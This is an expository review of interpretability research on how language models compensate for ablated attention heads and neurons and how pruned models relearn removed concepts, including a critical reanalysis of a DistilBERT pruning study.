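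The formula gives 0.7 logits of self-repair in each case. With a backup, a second component now does part of the early layer's work, whereas with reduced erasure, the later layer has only stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases by the size of the ablation effect, so they have to examine each later component. Even then, the interpretation is open to dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that even GPT-2's backup heads mostly reduce an opposition that was already active in the intact network.

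Erasure also occurs in networks that haven't been ablated. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that neurons that suppress particular tokens were densest in the final layers of every model it examined. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors with that many dimensions would have a cosine very close to zero. In the OLMo models, this pattern was absent early in pretraining and grew stronger as training continued. GPT-2 does not show the pattern, so it can't be the general explanation of self-repair.

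### Single heads on ordinary text

Replacing a whole layer is a drastic change, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using up to a million tokens of general text. A head typically has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

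Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but later components rarely made up for the whole loss. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. On some tokens, the rest of the network overcorrected, so the right token's logit was higher without the head. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much the ablation harmed the model's output. The near-proportional compensation that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23 therefore does not hold for single heads in general. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has one clear mechanism.

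### Repair by rescaling

Self-repair also appeared, unexpectedly, in the last layer of Pythia-1B. This model runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads. Only the final normalisation, LayerNorm, could respond to the ablation of one of those heads.

Suppose the scale is $S$ in the intact network and $S'$ after a last-layer head's ablation. The change in the correct token's logit is

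$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}-\frac{S}{S'}\,\mathrm{DE}$$

Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, because the head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. The network then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, $S/S'$, is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.02\times10-1.02\times0.5=-0.31$. The 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 logits lost, although no other component has changed its output.

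The strength of this effect depends on the kind of ablation. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had its largest direct effects. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. For another head in the model's last layer, replacing the output with zero sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been promoting that token.

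Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for possibly 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, and they advise treating the number as a rough indication. This share can be extreme on individual tokens, so they capped it between 0 and 100% before averaging. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling restores about 30% of the lost effect on most tokens, or that it restores all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the others.

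Other measurements suggest that rescaling can matter much less. Gong and colleagues held the normalisation at its ordinary values while they ablated GPT-2's name movers, and the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. In four chat models that judged whether statements were true, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they studied to rescaling. Their result doesn't directly contradict the 30%, because they replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a matching statement of the opposite kind. This doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm as ordinary ablation does.

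Whether rescaling counts as repair also depends partly on how the direct effect is defined. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let the final scale change when they calculate it. By their definition, the total effect of zeroing a head in Pythia-1B's last layer equals its direct effect, so there is nothing to repair. In GPT-2 small, the usual estimate, which holds the scale fixed, differed from theirs by about 49% of the average direct effect. The gap disappeared in versions of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. A modest difference between direct and total effect is therefore weak evidence of compensation unless the researcher has checked how much the scale contributes to it.

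An ablation can produce combinations of activations that no real text would, but two control experiments suggest that the remaining compensation is not just a reaction to this disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Ablating the name movers raised the importance of the documented backup heads far more than that of most other heads, but ablating the matched sets did not. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model. Disturbances of the same size as an ablation, but unrelated to what the ablated block had computed, did not reproduce the compensation.

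### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. The neuron that compensated most for an ablated head had often been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. When they ablated one head in a late layer of Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

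These neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token, and no neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists. Besides the few large responses, roughly 40% of the layer's neurons changed their contributions a little, in directions that partly cancelled out. A list of the neurons that compensate for a head on one prompt would therefore be a poor guide to which neurons compensate on the next.

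### Why networks might repair themselves

No one ablates a language model's heads in normal use, so self-repair looks like wasted capacity. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training sometimes damages a component by accident, which would favour networks that can tolerate the damage, though they stress that this is a conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, but the earliest one normally does it and removes the cue that would trigger the others. If a researcher ablates that head, the cue stays in the stream and can trigger the later heads to do the job.

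They found some support for this in GPT-2. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as if the task were already done. But nothing seemed to compensate for the loss of heads that perform basic operations, such as attending to the previous token. The hypothesis may therefore apply only to tasks that several heads can do.

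### What an ablation experiment can establish

Self-repair involves no learning, since the weights don't change, so it can't show how a network would recover through retraining. But it does show that a component can be important even if ablating it has little effect. Suppose a developer ablates a head, sees almost no change in how often the model refuses harmful requests, and concludes that further training can safely alter it. The head may contribute a great deal to refusal in the intact model, with later heads compensating when it is removed. Further training might change those later heads too, and the model would then lose both sources of refusal.

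Rushing and Nanda are less worried about research that only sorts components into important and unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even when later components restore part of their effect. Self-repair is more likely to cause mistakes about borderline components, or on narrow tasks where later components compensate almost fully.

Researchers can also miss a backup component because it does little until something else fails. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical results in every measurement made on each separately in the intact network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports a related problem with methods that copy activations from one run into another. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, these methods missed some components and exaggerated others, because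 a component's effect depended on what the rest of the network was doing.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues propose ablating the known components first and then looking for the ones whose ablation has become more damaging. This method ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. But the researcher has to know which components to remove first, and testing every combination is impractical. The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads and so about 67 million subsets. They included the backup heads in it, and removing random subsets or whole classes of heads affected the circuit and the full model similarly. But a targeted search then found subsets whose removal left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the model's original lead for the right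 name.

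## Whether ablation moves a function or reveals a response already present

When a network still gives the right answer after an ablation, the ablated component's function may have moved elsewhere, as in recruitment, where a backup takes over the lost work. The answer can also survive without the function moving, through a standing response such as reduced erasure, in which a later component was already opposing the ablated one and that opposition weakens.

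An ablation leaves the weights unchanged, so under either explanation, the connections that produce any response must have existed beforehand. The two explanations differ in how much the later component contributed before the ablation, and in whether it can support the answer without the ablated component.

### Copy suppression

The clearest standing response comes from layer 10, head 7 (head 10.7) of GPT-2 small, an attention head that *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analysed in detail. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because that word is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except this suppression, it kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text.

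In the indirect-object task, the name mover heads predict "Mary", and head 10.7 responds by lowering the logit for "Mary". If a researcher ablates the name movers, head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" much less, so the logit falls by less than the name movers had contributed, although head 10.7 has not started to copy names. This head and a similar one in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured in later components.

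Judging by the weights, the name movers' output makes the suppressing heads attend more to the copied name and the backup heads attend less to it. Without the name movers, the suppressing heads lower the name's logit less, while the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it. Both changes favor the correct name, but only the backup heads take over the copying. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal that reduces the backup heads' attention to the name, but most of it lies outside the direction that raises the name's own logit.

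Copy suppression is useful even in a network that has not been ablated. Removing head 10.7's direct effect was enough to turn GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. This part of self-repair may therefore be a by-product of a head that improves ordinary predictions, so training need not have prepared the network for damage.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is a response already present before ablation. An ordinary ablation can't test this well because it compares only two levels of the earlier component's signal, the normal level and the level left after ablation. So they changed the signal in steps.

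Four chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judged whether statements were true. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Suppose a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. Their midpoint, $m=(a+a')/2$, gives no information about which statement the model is reading. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron's activation to

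$$a(\lambda)=m+\lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}$$

and call $\lambda$ the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, a dose of 0 removes its signal, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's activation.

Any ablation of the neuron corresponds to some dose, though usually not one the researcher chose. If the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero then gives a dose of −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one. This reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, even if the researcher meant only to remove it. Replacing the activation with its average gives a dose near 0 overall, but the dose varies between prompts. In GPT-2 small, this replacement gave one name mover a dose below −1 or above 1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

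At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, under the same intervention on the core, and recorded how far the right verdict's lead fell. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly its contribution follows the core. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. If $\gamma$ is positive, the component is a relay. It passes on some of the core's signal, so it contributes less as that signal weakens.

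The table applies the law to three neurons, using the coefficients that Ahmad and colleagues fitted. Contributions are in logits, and a negative contribution counts against the correct verdict.

| Neuron | own | γ | Core intact (λ = 1) | No signal (λ = 0) | Signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 27, no. 13033 | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral, layer 24, no. 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
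| Qwen, layer 27, no. 15192 | 0.149 | 0.049 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.100 |

When the core loses its signal, the contribution of the Qwen neuron in the top row to the right verdict rises from −2.95 to −1.79 logits. The neuron has not taken over any of the core's function, because it still lowers the right verdict's logit, even when the signal is fully reversed. An ordinary ablation study would nevertheless count the 1.16-logit gain as self-repair.

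The Mistral neuron is also a counterweight, but it contributes almost nothing while the core is intact and begins to support the right verdict when the signal disappears. A dormant backup should behave this way, even though the neuron's response is linear. The slope shows that a component makes up for some of the loss, but we also need the value of "own" to tell whether the component now supports the right verdict or only opposes it less.

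Ahmad and colleagues found 52 counterweights. Most of them, including those with the largest slopes, oppose the correct verdict in the intact model. But by the fitted coefficients, at least eight already support it there, and support it more when the core weakens.

### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues chose the later components from the weights alone, by looking for outputs that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". The core could affect 81 of them, and 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio might differ if the components were chosen another way.

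They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted 65 to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. Slightly curved lines predicted them better. The response is therefore smooth and nearly straight, but a straight line isn't the only shape that fits. Below a dose of −1, this relationship soon breaks down for most components.

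The slopes can be partly predicted from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each later component reads. Components with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes, positive or negative, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, alignment predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about as well, so it may reflect the component's general importance as much as its response to the core.

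The response also existed before instruction tuning. In both the base and chat versions of Gemma, 11 components worked against the right verdict, and all 11 switched to contributing to it when the researchers set the dose far enough below zero. Tuning made the models' verdicts much stronger but left these responses in the same components.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the method on a circuit that other researchers had mapped, which GPT-2 small uses for the indirect-object task. They varied the signal of two name movers and measured the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7 had the largest slope, at −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13. Two known backup heads showed no measurable response. The remaining head, the second suppressing head, had a curved response, apparently because it receives much of the name movers' signal through head 10.7.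 Its response became nearly straight when the researchers varied head 10.7 together with the name movers.

Ahmad's account of self-repair as released opposition describes head 10.7 well but the backup heads less well. Gong and colleagues report that the backup heads together already added 0.57 logits to the right name's lead in the intact network. A head with a negative slope and a positive contribution already supports the answer, and the name movers limit how much it adds.

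### Searching for dormant backups

Gong and colleagues start from the recruitment explanation. They wanted to find the heads that limit the damage from ablating the name movers to 0.28 of a 2.57-logit lead. Their method, conditional co-ablation, has four steps:

1. Ablate each candidate head alone and record how all the logits change.
2. Ablate the known main heads together.
3. With those heads still ablated, ablate each candidate again and record the further change.
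4. Rank the candidates by how much larger the second change is than the first.

To measure the size of a change, they take the variance of the changes in the logits, weighting each token by its original probability:

$$\mathcal{E}(v)=\sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2,\qquad \bar v=\sum_i p_i v_i$$

The subtraction in the last step matters because some heads are important whether or not the name movers are present. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed picked out the known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941. Ranking them by their importance after the removal, without the subtraction, gave 0.758, and the best standard method that used only the intact network gave 0.665.

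Gong's proof that a perfectly dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact network uses an example that we can reduce to one logit:

$$L=q+(1-q)\,b$$

Here $q$ is 1 while the main component works and 0 after we ablate it. The backup's activation $b$ is 1, or 0 if we ablate it. A third, irrelevant component also has activation 1, but it doesn't affect $L$, so it isn't in the formula. In the intact network, $L$ is 1 with or without the backup, and a small change in $b$ has no effect because $1-q=0$. The backup and the irrelevant component therefore have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score computed from these three measurements is equal for both. Once we ablate the main component, ablating the backup as well lowers $L$ from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

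If $q$ falls gradually from 1 to 0, the backup contributes $1-q$. This is Ahmad's law with $q$ as the dose, an "own" of 1 and a $\gamma$ of −1. The perfectly dormant backup in the proof is therefore also a counterweight, and the two papers are mathematically compatible.

Real backup heads are easier to find than the one in the proof. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads in the intact network by how closely the size of their outputs varied with the size of the name movers' outputs, and this ranking scored 0.93. Ranking heads by their attention to the right name scored 0.96. Neither result contradicts the proof, which covers scores based on one component's activation, gradient and ablation effect. But a researcher who knows what the main heads do can often find candidate backups without ablating anything.

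Conditional co-ablation is less well tested outside this circuit, because nobody has a comparable list of known backups for another task. Gong and colleagues instead measured how much each head contributed to repair, by ablating a set of main heads and holding the head being tested at its ordinary output. Across 12 tests with four kinds of main heads, a head's growth in importance correlated positively with its contribution to repair in 11. The average correlation was only 0.12, so the ranking can help choose heads for further tests but can't replace those tests.

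### A switch or a gradual response

If a backup switches on only when the main component fails, its contribution should stay flat as the main component's signal weakens and then rise sharply. A response that was already present should change steadily from the start. Gong and colleagues measured this in the same backup heads by removing the name movers' output a quarter at a time and checking how much of the right name's lead was lost when they also ablated a backup head.

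| Share of name movers' output removed | Average further loss from ablating a backup head (logits) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The loss is already above zero at the start and rises in nearly equal steps, which favours Ahmad's view that the response is gradual. The backup heads' average importance more than doubles, which supports Gong's view that they matter more after the ablation. However, these averages would also rise smoothly if each head switched on abruptly, but at different points for different heads or prompts. Ahmad's lines are also averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, so neither study rules out a threshold on individual prompts.

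The two studies disagree about one head. Gong and colleagues present head 10.6 as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 logits when they ablate the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.012 for it, indistinguishable from zero. But Gong ablated three name movers, while Ahmad varied two. Ablation also removes a head's whole output, whereas Ahmad's method changes only the part that depends on which name is right. Head 10.6 may respond to the rest of the name movers' output, which would fit McDougall's finding about the signal that suppresses backup heads. Ahmad's result also depends on how the contribution is measured, since all ten heads responded under another version of the metric.

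The two methods mostly pick out different components. A suppressing head has less to suppress once the name movers are gone, so ablating it then has less effect, and conditional co-ablation should rank it low. Ahmad's method, by contrast, gives the largest slope to head 10.7, which is a suppressing head.

### Both responses in one network

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of response together. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name, then divided the gap between the expected and actual loss into three parts: weaker suppression by known copy-suppression heads, the net change in all other components, and the final normalisation.

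In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten of these heads produced 0.97 logits of self-repair. Weaker suppression by the known suppressing heads accounted for 0.32, other components for 0.51, and normalisation for 0.14. Excluding normalisation, weaker suppression accounts for 39% of the repair, the same share that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The known suppressing heads had lowered the right name's lead by only 0.41 logits in the intact network, so the loss of their opposition could not explain all 0.97. The 0.51 from other components does not measure recruitment alone, because it would also include any that merely opposed the answer less.

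The amount of self-repair, and how much of it comes from weaker suppression, varies by model. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In the 410-million-parameter model, self-repair slightly exceeded the loss, and weaker suppression alone offset about 73% of it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost, and weaker suppression offset little more than 10% of the loss. The larger model had much less suppression to weaken, equal to about 5% of the correct name's lead, compared with 25% in the smaller one. Other attention heads also compensated less in the larger models. Results from GPT-2 small may therefore overstate self-repair in larger networks, at least on this task. Factors other than size also matter, since McGrath and colleagues found about 70% compensation for whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter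 model.

In studies that ablated whole heads, normalisation played a modest role. It supplied about 14% of the repair in Gupta's GPT-2 XL example and could explain about a fifth of the backup heads' growth in importance in Gong's study. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate was 30%.

Ahmad and colleagues got their upper limit of 4.5% by replacing activations, which sometimes lengthened the residual stream, and they say that this low figure doesn't carry over to ablations that delete a component. Rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it can't explain why one Gemma neuron went from −1.42 to +0.47 logits on true statements when the core's signal was reversed. Rescaling therefore seems to be a minor part of self-repair in these experiments, and how much it contributes depends on the ablation.

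### When it is fair to say that a function has moved

The best evidence is what a later component contributes after an earlier one is ablated. If that contribution is zero or negative, as with the Qwen neuron that still counts against the right verdict, the later component does not perform the lost function. Performance can still drop only slightly, because the network has lost one source of support for the answer and some of the opposition to it. A developer who sees only the small drop might search for a backup that doesn't exist.

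If the contribution is positive, the later component can perform some of the function by itself. "Moved" is still misleading for a temporary ablation, because the later component was already connected to the same task. It would be more accurate to say that the function has two locations, and that one normally suppresses the other. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability would have to address both locations.

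The distinction matters more when the change to the network is permanent. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54. Nobody had retrained the model, and the later components will keep compensating as long as the damaged weights remain.

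## Pruning a concept's neurons and retraining

If developers permanently remove part of a network and then retrain it, the network may rebuild the lost function somewhere else. The paper most often cited on this possibility is Lo, Cohen and Barez's *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). They set to zero the weights of the neurons that responded most to place names, retrained the models, and checked which neurons now responded to them. They concluded that the concept had moved to earlier layers, into neurons that already handled similar meanings. The models did recover, but the evidence for both parts of that conclusion is weaker than it first appears.

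### The experiment

Lo and colleagues used three small models: DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. The paper describes GPT-2 as having 1.5 billion parameters, but it reports results for layers 0 to 12, which fits the smallest version. They first fine-tuned each model for three epochs (passes through the data) on CoNLL-2003, a set of news sentences with every name labelled as a person, place, organisation or other.

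To find the neurons for place names, they took each neuron's average activation on place names and compared it with its average on other words:

$$r_i=\left|\bar a_i(\text{place})-\bar a_i(\text{other})\right|$$

They then pruned the half of the neurons with the largest differences. Judging by the paper's numbering, these "neurons" are the 768 values that each layer passes to the next, not the hidden units of the MLP layers, and the input embeddings count as layer 0.

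Lo and colleagues tracked the concept with two measures, saliency and similarity. A neuron's saliency is its rank by $r_i$, in groups of 100, scaled so that the top hundred neurons score 1 and the last group scores close to 0. Similarity measures how close in meaning the words a neuron responded to before pruning are to those it responded to after retraining. They took the five words that activated the neuron most at each stage, converted them into vectors that place words with related meanings close together, averaged the vectors for each stage, and computed the cosine between the two averages. They counted a similarity above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

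They scored the models by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's labelled names that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of the true names that it finds) as $2PR/(P+R)$. These are the results for DistilBERT:

| Stage | F1, all names (mean of three runs) | F1, place names (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| Two epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.941 |
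| Eight epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.955 |

Pruning ruined the labelling of every kind of name. When Lo and colleagues instead pruned the half of the model that responded most to person names, the overall score fell to 0.037, almost the same as when they pruned the half that responded most to place names. Half of a model is a lot to remove, so the drop in score is weak evidence that the pruned half held the concept of place names in particular.

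### Did the concept move to earlier layers?

The main evidence that the concept moved is a change in which layer of DistilBERT had the most neurons with a saliency above 0.5. It was layer 6 before pruning and layer 4 after eight epochs of retraining.

Part of this change follows from how the measure works. A neuron ranked just below the cutoff has a saliency of about 0.5. Once the neurons above it are pruned, it ranks first and scores 1, even if its responses haven't changed.

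Pruning also took far more neurons from the late layers, so fewer remained there to be counted. The paper's percentages appear to be each layer's share of all salient neurons, since they add up to 100. If the layers are equal in size, we can estimate what proportion of each layer's remaining neurons was salient:

| Layer | Share of all salient neurons, before | Share of all salient neurons, after | Salient neurons within the layer, before | Salient among the layer's survivors, after |
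|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 9.0% | 43% | 28% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 13.5% | 40% | 39% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 36% | 45% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 16.3% | 40% | 47% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 20.1% | 47% | 67% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 16.0% | 67% | 84% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 9.0% | 77% | 69% |

By this rough estimate, the concept was still densest in the last three layers, and its peak had moved from layer 6 to layer 5. According to a caption in the paper, the most salient neurons were still in the later layers after retraining.

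The "before" and "after" columns in the DistilGPT2 table are almost certainly swapped. As printed, they show a larger move, with the last layer's share of salient neurons falling from 25.8% to 7.8%. But the paper's table for random pruning gives the last layer of the same base model a share of only 7.0% before pruning. Also, the percentages in the "before" column are all multiples of 1/1300 and those in the "after" column are multiples of 1/2700, which implies that the number of salient neurons doubled, when pruning should have roughly halved it.

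With the columns exchanged, the last layer's share rose from 7.8% to 25.8%. In GPT-2 it rose from 0.8% to 11.2%. According to the paper's text, average saliency in DistilGPT2 rose more in layer 5 than in layer 6, which is hard to reconcile with the corrected table. Still, only the DistilBERT results reasonably support a move to earlier layers, and that move was small.

### Random pruning did more damage

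Lo and colleagues also removed the same number of neurons at random, but only from DistilGPT2. The collapse to 0.034 happened in DistilBERT, so it has no random baseline. In DistilGPT2, F1 for all names changed as follows:

| Stage | Targeted pruning | Random pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Two epochs of retraining | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Four epochs | 0.472 | 0.402 |
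| Eight epochs | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Random pruning cut the model's score by half, and targeted pruning cut it by about a ninth. Lo and colleagues treat the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that fast recovery is specific to concept neurons. A simpler explanation is that the model had less to recover after targeted pruning. If the model had relied on the targeted neurons, removing them should have lowered its score more than removing random ones did.

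The corrected table suggests why it didn't. Targeted pruning removed about a quarter of the neurons in the last layer and only one from layer 0, while random pruning would have removed about half of the neurons in each. The ranking may have spared the parts of DistilGPT2 that matter most for processing the input and producing the labels.

The final scores are also higher than the original ones, evidently because the model had not finished learning the task in its first three epochs. Retraining therefore mixed recovery from pruning with further learning. The paper doesn't include an unpruned model trained for eight more epochs, which would have separated the two.

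### Were the new neurons already suited to the concept?

One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT shows what Lo and colleagues mean by neurons that were "primed" for the concept. Its top five words originally included "Bronze", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After retraining, they still included "Bronze" and "Egyptian", along with the place-related words "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Another neuron switched from surnames such as "Peterson" to places such as "Congo" and "Delhi".

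Other cases fit less well. One of the most salient neurons after two epochs had previously responded to "Homer", "Says" and some numbers, but now responded to "Lumpur" and "Hampshire". In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency for place names also tended to have high similarity, but in DistilGPT2 most neurons had a similarity above 0.5 regardless of saliency, so similarity didn't distinguish the neurons that had taken up the concept.

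The results for person names in DistilBERT are mixed. Lo and colleagues report that individual neurons with higher saliency tend to have higher similarity, but the layer averages show the opposite pattern. Layer 6 had the highest average saliency of the layers they report (0.872) and the lowest average similarity (0.043). They warn against drawing a definite link between the two measures. A stronger test would use the original model to predict, before retraining, which of the surviving neurons will take up the concept.

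### A surviving trace or fresh learning

A pruned model can recover a concept in two ways. The remaining weights may still hold information about the concept, a surviving trace that a little training makes usable again. Or the model may learn the concept from the retraining data, much as a model that had never learned it would. We can infer little from this fresh learning about what pruning left behind.

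Lo and colleagues retrained DistilBERT on the same labelled data they had used at the start. The data contains 7,140 labelled place names, so the model processed 14,280 in two epochs, counting repeats. It originally took three epochs to reach its score of 0.937, so a return to 0.915 in two isn't clearly faster than learning the task the first time.

Lo and colleagues did not include a control in which the pruned model is retrained without labels for the pruned concept. For example, they could have retrained it on people, organisations and other names, left place names out of the loss, and then tested it on places. Labelling the places as "not a name" instead would have taught the model to ignore them. The same training could then be given to a model that had never learned to label places. If the pruned model improved more on places than this second model did, that would be evidence that a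 trace of the concept had survived pruning.

*Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading* recreates a similar experiment from 1986 by Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski. A small network learns 20 pairs of words and meanings, loses half of its weights at random, and relearns 18 of the pairs. Its accuracy on the other two partly recovers, even though it wasn't retrained on them.

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and with weights (1, 2) it correctly gives 3 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, 0). Suppose damage lowers both weights by 1, to (0, 1), so the outputs fall to 1 and 0. If we retrain the network on the first input only, gradient descent changes both weights equally until they reach (1, 2), and the second output is right again. A new network that starts from (0, 0) and gets the same training ends at (1.5, 1.5), so its second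 output is 1.5 instead of 1. The damaged network did better because the damage had not changed the difference between its weights. Stone and Jupp proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* that this kind of recovery necessarily occurs when a network stores its associations as distributed representations, in which many associations share the same weights.

Later studies have compared damaged or edited networks with ones that never had the knowledge. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made image classifiers forget chosen examples, which cut accuracy on those examples to around 50%. Training on only the remaining examples restored it to nearly 100%, but accuracy stayed at 50% in a model that had never seen the forgotten examples. The result can depend on the data, though. *UNO* (2025) made a similar comparison for image generators. A forgotten attribute of faces returned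 more readily than in a model retrained without it, while forgotten handwritten digits returned less readily.

Another way to rule out fresh learning is to choose a task that the network could not learn in the time allowed. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to decide whether the number of ones among certain digits is odd or even. This is extremely hard to learn without also training on easier versions. For example, none of 40 networks learned a 16-digit version within two billion examples. The researchers pruned networks that had learned a nine-digit version, then retrained them on that version alone for 1,000 steps, too few to learn it from scratch. Performance still recovered after substantial pruning, so part of the mechanism must have survived.

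Traces of this kind may well have survived in DistilBERT too, but its retraining gives no evidence of them. The experiment can show where a concept ends up when a pruned model is retrained on plenty of relevant examples, but not that a deployed model would regain a removed concept from unrelated training. The second case is more worrying for a developer who has pruned a dangerous ability.

### Larger models

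Nobody seems to have used a larger model to repeat the whole experiment of pruning a concept's most responsive neurons, retraining the model, and tracking where the concept ends up. Three studies cover parts of it.

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that specialise in mathematics or programming. They ranked MLP neurons by how much more active they were on the model's speciality than on conversation and general questions. Removing about the top 10% destroyed the speciality and left other abilities fairly stable. But the researchers retrained only the models that had lost their least specialised neurons. The larger mathematics model's score, for example, fell from 94.5% to 57.9% when it lost 35% of them, and fine-tuning brought it back to 73.8%. The study did not test whether the model could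 recover from losing the top 10%.

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters, and overwrote the experts that mattered most for grammar with random weights. Accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences fell from 75.4% to 57.4%, where guessing gives 50%. They then froze the overwritten experts and retrained the intact ones. Training on everyday dialogues raised accuracy to 65.4%, recovering a little under half of the loss. Training on the kind of sentences used in the grammar test raised it to 98.9%, well above the original score, so new learning must account for a good part of that gain. The partial recovery from dialogue suggests more strongly that a trace of the original grammar knowledge survived, but dialogue also teaches grammar, and the researchers didn't examine which experts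 had taken over.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code. They compared removing the neurons that seemed least important for Python with removing random ones. After a moderate amount of retraining, the two models performed equally well. Which neurons are removed may therefore matter much less after retraining on relevant data than immediately after pruning.

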